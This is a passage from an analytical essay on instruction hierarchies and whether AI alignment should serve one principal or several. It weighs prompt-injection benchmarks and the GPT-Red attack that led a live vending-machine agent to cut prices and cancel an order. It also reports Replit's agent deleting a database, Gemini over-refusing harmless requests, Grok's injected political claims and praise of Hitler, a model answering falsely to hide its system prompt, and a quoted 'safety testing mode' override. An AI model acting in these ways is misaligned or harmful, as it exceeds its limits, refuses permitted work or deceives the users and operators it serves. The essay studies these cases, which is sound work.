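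These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 54 percent chance of at least one success at a rate of 3.77 percent, and a 1 percent chance at 0.05 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker may learn from failures, or a model that resists an attack once may resist it every time.

The rates also depend on who is attacking. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers found one in 13 percent. An unchanged model that looks safe after a human test may therefore look much weaker a few months later.

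### Is resisting an injection a way of settling a conflict?

In OpenAI's terms, a direct injection comes from the user, who is a principal. When a student tries to trick the maths tutor into giving the answer, the model has to choose between what the operator wants and what the student wants. Sol's low failure rate is therefore evidence that it sides with the higher-ranked party. It is weaker evidence about conflicts between legitimate interests, because the same rate can cover both students who want an answer and users who want help with fraud.

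An injection through a tool usually comes from someone the model was never meant to serve. If the traveller's assistant refuses to send a passport number to a stranger who hid an instruction in a web page, no principal has to give way to another, because the traveller, the airline and the model's developer all want it to refuse. The stranger had no right to the number.

Wallace and colleagues treat attacks as conflicts among the business that built the product, the user and third-party inputs. These are conflicts only in the loose sense that a burglary is a conflict between a homeowner and a burglar. The multi-principal view concerns parties with legitimate claims, so better defenses against attacks are not evidence for or against it.

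The harder cases involve tool output from someone who has a claim on what the assistant does. McCauley and colleagues note that a system can give a tool authority, for example by requiring the assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. Kariyappa and Suh point out that when an email asks for information, the assistant should just report the request if the user wants a summary, but act on it if the user tells the assistant to reply. In both cases a principal grants the authority, so a hierarchy can handle them.

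The traveller's assistant might instead open a shared booking and find a note from the fellow passenger asking it not to pass on the passenger's details. Wallace and colleagues assumed, in the first version of their work, that a model should ignore every instruction it meets while browsing or using tools. Such a model would score perfectly on an injection test but might wrong the passenger by sharing those details.

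A test can also count a response that wrongs the user as a success. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, a user asks what the first message of the chat says, and the model learns to reply that the user's question is the first message. The reply is false, but it protects the operator's system prompt. Showing that a model follows the ranking doesn't establish that the operator should win such conflicts.

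Most resistance to injection through tools should therefore count as progress on authority failures, not on conflicts between principals. Both views predicted that training would work on authority failures.

### From benchmarks to real use

The benchmark gains are about equally likely under both views. If anything, such quick progress slightly favors Critch's expectation that companies will solve the obedience problem for commercial reasons. But following a simple rule about passwords falls far short of trying to do what a principal wants in every situation, so the gains should not much surprise a defender of the single-principal-first view.

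The benchmarks don't measure whether failures in deployed products changed, and only such a change could distinguish between the two views here. McCauley and colleagues say their categories don't represent how often incidents happen in deployment or how serious they are. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's attack rates aren't the probability of a breach in a real product.

Real products can fail this way. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an exploit against a production system in which a malicious email caused confidential files to leak. OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. These cases show that laboratory attacks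 can carry over to working systems, but two successful attacks aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, and neither case includes a comparison of the same product before and after hierarchy training.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is an OpenAI test of two models on difficult requests drawn from production and from human attackers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer unnecessary refusals. These requests are more realistic than invented ones, but OpenAI selected them for their difficulty, so they don't represent typical use. Astra also differs from Sol in far more than its hierarchy training, so the test can't isolate the effect of that training. A September 2026 update to the alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

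A better study would count hijacked tasks per million, before and after the training, among agents with the same permissions. The permissions need to match because they largely determine how much damage an attack can do. If an operator starts requiring human approval for payments, losses will fall even if the model is as easy to fool as before. Replit's separation of its databases likewise reduced losses from accidental deletions.

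Many of the recorded failures would happen even if models ranked instructions perfectly. Replit's agent had no competing instruction to follow when it deleted the database, and neither did Claude when it sent the false police tip. The same is true of many complaints on developers' forums about agents that do more than their users asked. The single-principal-first view can still be right that better alignment would prevent such failures, but training would have to teach agents what their principals want as well as whose instructions come first.

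## Which conflicts does an instruction hierarchy leave undecided?

The multi-principal view predicts that some failures will remain even when a model follows its ranking perfectly. Rank leaves at least four gaps:

| Gap | Example with the airline's chatbot |
|---|---|
| A third party gives no instructions and so has no rank | The traveller asks for a fellow passenger's booking details |
| Two users have equal rank | Two people share a booking, and one asks for a refund while the other asks for a later flight |
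| An operator may restrict a user but not turn the AI against that user | The airline tells the chatbot to steer people towards vouchers |
| The party at the top is in the wrong | The model's developer makes it push a political claim in unrelated conversations |

In their published rules, OpenAI and Anthropic fill these gaps mainly with protections that operators and users can't remove, and with the model's own judgment. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

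### People with no rank

In the previous Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. None of these levels covers a passenger who never writes to the chatbot.

OpenAI protects such people mainly through root rules, which nobody in the conversation can override. In one of its examples, an operator authorises a library assistant to print any book in full, and a user asks for one. The model should refuse because a root rule protects authors' rights, even though the author has no rank in the hierarchy. According to Mowshowitz, the newest version puts more emphasis on root rules against exposing private information, which would help the fellow passenger.

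Where no root rule applies, how an outsider is treated depends on how the model interprets its instructions. Under the previous version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models were supposed to consider third parties' likely preferences when interpreting instructions. The newest version makes "care" one of five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. But a model can consider the passenger's wishes and still do what the traveller asks.

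OpenAI may have weakened its protection against side effects. It used to have a root rule that models should favour methods that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. Mowshowitz reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

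Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment. Its constitution tells Claude to treat instructions from outsiders as information and to weigh the harm a request could do to them, including its likelihood, severity and reversibility. This can protect people no rule mentions, but the passenger can't know in advance how Claude will weigh the request.

Refusing a request may not be enough to protect an outsider. Under OpenAI's previous version, a model should refuse to help if the traveller reveals a plan to follow the passenger home, but it shouldn't act as a whistleblower or vigilante. OpenAI may refer an imminent threat to the police after automated monitoring detects it and a person reviews it. The passenger's safety then depends on OpenAI's staff as well as on the model.

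### Two users who disagree

Under the previous version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should follow the later of two instructions with the same rank. This works well when one traveller asks for a refund and then decides to fly after all, but when two people share the chat, it favours whoever types last. The message format OpenAI describes has a field for the role, such as "user", but none for which user wrote the message, so an operator who wants the model to tell users apart has to add that information.

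Anthropic's constitution lets the operator give different users authority over different matters. For example, one colleague might control a project's design and another its budget. The operator, who ranks above both users, then decides whose instructions prevail. This works as long as both users are in the same operator's product and the operator has thought about the problem.

When each user has a separate agent, there may be nobody with the authority to settle a conflict. *MPAC* describes three relatives whose agents plan a five-day trip. One agent argues for camping and another for a boutique hotel. Since none of the relatives can overrule the others, the disagreement can end only if they agree, have already adopted a policy for settling it, or accept an arbiter.

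The MPAC protocol makes agents announce what they intend to do before they do it, so that conflicts surface early. If nobody resolves a conflict in time, the protocol freezes the disputed part of the plan. In a test, three agents reviewing code spent about 3 seconds on coordination with MPAC, compared with about 69 seconds when they worked in turn and a human mediated between them. The test doesn't show that the resulting decisions were fair. A freeze also favours anyone who doesn't want the plan to go ahead, such as the relative who would rather stay at home.

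### Restricting a user or working against one

Operators need to restrict their chatbots for ordinary reasons. In OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant steers customers away from competitors' products and a recipe app declines to discuss sport. OpenAI gives operators "broad latitude" because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market".

The market argument is plausible for a recipe app, which a dissatisfied user can replace in a minute. It is much weaker for the traveller, who chose the airline for its route and price and can't switch to a competitor's chatbot to get this refund.

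Anthropic's constitution explicitly allows operators to limit how Claude helps users but not to turn it against users' interests. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It also shouldn't deceive users in ways that damage their interests, or help break the law at their expense.

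These rules settle the easy versions of the voucher case. A chatbot that says it can't discuss refunds is restricting the traveller, while one that says no refund exists is working against the traveller. But suppose the chatbot accurately describes the voucher, calls it the quickest option and mentions refunds only if asked. Many shop assistants sell this way, and the traveller may still lose money. The rules leave the model to judge when selective emphasis becomes manipulation, and the airline and the traveller would probably disagree about that.

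The trustee-like duties Lange proposes are stricter. They fall on whoever controls the relevant part of the system, so a developer that trains a model and an operator that configures it could share them. Correcting the model's behaviour wouldn't be enough to meet them. Even if training made the chatbot mention refunds every time, the airline would still profit from vouchers and still write the system prompt, so it would face the same conflict of interest in its next decision.

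Lange says a company should remove such a conflict if it can. If it can't, the company should shield decisions about users from the commercial interest, for example by separating the teams responsible for each. If that fails, it should stop the activity. Because the duties depend on reliance, they protect someone who has confided in a chatbot for months more than a traveller who uses one once. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

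### When the top of the ranking is wrong

OpenAI has placed some limits on itself. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, so even a system message can't override them. In one example, the model receives a system message stating that it is in a "safety testing mode" and should ignore all safety policies, but it should still refuse a request for sexual content involving a minor. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also promises that OpenAI will never use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

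These limits protect users from a rogue or hasty instruction, but not from a deliberate change to the rules. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, so it can rewrite a root rule and train the next model on the new version. Publishing the spec at least gives outsiders a chance to notice and object.

Anthropic's constitution goes further by telling Claude to refuse if Anthropic itself asks for something seriously unethical. Claude can act as a conscientious objector, but it shouldn't lie to Anthropic, sabotage its work, resist being shut down or try to take control. According to Mowshowitz, the newest Model Spec also tells models to report disagreements and any signs of compromised oversight, while supporting correction and shutdown.

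Giving a model more freedom to disobey bad developers means it can also overrule a good one by mistake. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which could undermine the people it is supposed to help. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show how the model should handle hard cases.

### Gemini's pictures of people

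In February 2024 users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of historical figures and got images that included Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation.

Raghavan said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He said Google had not wanted Gemini to create historically inaccurate pictures or refuse to depict any particular group.

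On this account, Gemini over-applied what Google had taught it. The tuning may instead have called for variety in every picture, in which case the model followed its tuning and Google had specified badly what it wanted. Either way, the pictures of soldiers were a failure toward the instruction-giver, because neither Google nor a user who wanted an accurate picture got what they wanted. Ranking one above the other would have made no difference.

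Values still conflict when a request leaves a choice open. Raghavan gave the example of a request for a picture of someone walking a dog, where Google thought that users around the world might want to see a range of people. Others might want pictures that match their local population, or might object to any deliberate adjustment. Leaving the model unadjusted is also a choice, since it would reproduce the proportions in the training data. The user hasn't said whom to show, so the hierarchy has no instructions to rank, but the model still has to depict someone.

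The dispute has since reached government policy. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures as an example of what agencies should avoid buying. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) point out in *Prompt Governance?* that the order treats system prompts as something government can inspect and regulate. The order doesn't produce agreement about the dog walker, but it gives the government, a large customer, more influence over the answer.

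### Grok's system prompts in 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt behind Grok's replies early that morning. Under the change, Grok had to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its internal policies and core values.

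By this account, Grok followed an instruction in its system prompt and had no obvious way to tell that the person who wrote it lacked permission. Better hierarchy training might have made the model follow the instruction more consistently. The failure was among people at xAI, where someone who could edit the prompt had no right to make that change. xAI responded by publishing its prompts, tightening its review of changes and setting up round-the-clock monitoring.

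It is less clear whose values were in dispute. xAI disowned the instruction, so if its statement is accurate, the episode counts as a failure toward xAI. But Musk himself had made similar claims about South Africa, and xAI didn't name the person responsible. If xAI's leadership had wanted the change, this would have been a conflict failure that put xAI's wishes ahead of the interests of Grok's users and the public.

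In the second episode, on 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok too susceptible to X users' posts. The company traced the behaviour to a few lines instructing Grok to be blunt without fear of offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

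According to xAI, these lines led Grok to copy the extremism in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". So Grok put its tone instructions ahead of other values that xAI says it wanted the model to keep. Ranking users below the system prompt would not have fixed this, because the system prompt told Grok to take its tone from users.

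Grok's praise for Hitler was mostly a failure toward the developer, because nobody at xAI appears to have wanted it, even though the people the posts insulted bore much of the harm. But xAI chose to accept some offence when it told Grok not to fear causing it, and the people offended had no say in that choice. Whatever harm xAI knowingly accepted was therefore a conflict failure.

A week later xAI described another fault, in its new model, Grok 4. When asked for its opinion, the model sometimes reasoned that it had none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt to fix this. The model had apparently inferred, without being told, that it should defer to its highest-ranked principal when no one had been assigned authority over a question. That inference may be natural for a system trained to rank its principals, but the user hadn't asked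 for Musk's opinion.

These episodes are weaker evidence for the multi-principal view than they first appear, because the companies disowned the worst output each time and the model clearly followed its instructions as ranked only in May. But the episodes show that better obedience to the system prompt gives little protection when the system prompt causes the problem.

The tobacco example in the previous Model Spec is a clearer case, because OpenAI stands by the result. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first raising ethical objections. Future smokers might reasonably disagree, but they have no rank in the hierarchy, and no root rule forbids the plan. OpenAI argues that adults should be free to pursue legal projects without a lecture. That is reasonable, but even a model that follows this principle perfectly sides with the entrepreneur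 over future smokers.

### Is this a question of governance?

A defender of the single-principal-first view can reply that none of this is an alignment problem. Legislators, courts, companies and the public should decide whether a model should help tobacco companies, or whom it should draw walking a dog. Once they have, they need an AI that reliably follows the rule.

OpenAI makes a related argument in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. It prefers a published chain of command that people can criticise, even if some disagree with particular results. It also reports that writing trade-offs down precisely often makes real consensus possible.

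The evidence on system prompts supports part of this reply. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve. They warn that regulating a prompt's text doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. An agreement between airlines and passengers about refunds would therefore achieve little if chatbots followed it only some of the time.

But OpenAI also concedes a point that the multi-principal view depends on. "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make", it says, so the need for value judgments won't disappear as models improve. LaCroix reaches a similar conclusion from the multi-principal side, arguing that because alignment is relative to a principal, institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

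Defenders of the multi-principal view answer the governance reply by arguing that a deployed system has to act before people have reached agreement. If Gemini draws the dog walker, it has to give the person an appearance while the public is still debating representation. Refusing to draw people, as Google had it do for months, also disappoints users who wanted a picture. OpenAI's previous rule was to default to inaction when two root principles conflicted, and MPAC freezes a disputed plan, but in both cases someone benefits from the delay.

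The consensus that OpenAI describes is also narrower than the word suggests. Dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, and any employee can propose a change. Outsiders can send feedback, but final approval comes from inside the company. The fellow passenger can't vote on the privacy rule and probably doesn't know it exists.

The governance reply depends on institutions producing rules in time and developers adopting them, and obedient AI doesn't guarantee either. The multi-principal answer shows that someone has to choose a default, but not that choosing one is a hard research problem. Companies have long made decisions before society agreed on them, and a developer can pick a reasonable default, publish it and revise it when people object.

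Defenders of the strong single-principal-first view would have to show that this process works for people with no rank in the hierarchy. That would take cases in which outsiders objected to a published rule, the developer or a regulator changed it, and the model's behaviour then changed enough to reduce the harm. Defenders would also have to show that this happens more readily where models follow their instructions more reliably. xAI's publication of its prompts makes such objections easier but doesn't show that outsiders can get a rule changed.

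Defenders of the multi-principal view would have to find failures in real use where the model followed its rules exactly, the company stood by the result, and someone with a legitimate claim lost out. They could look for such failures by taking a random sample of conversations, removing those in which the model broke its published rules, and asking people from each affected group to judge the rest. They would also have to show that research on serving several parties reduces these failures more than the same effort spent on making models follow a better rule.
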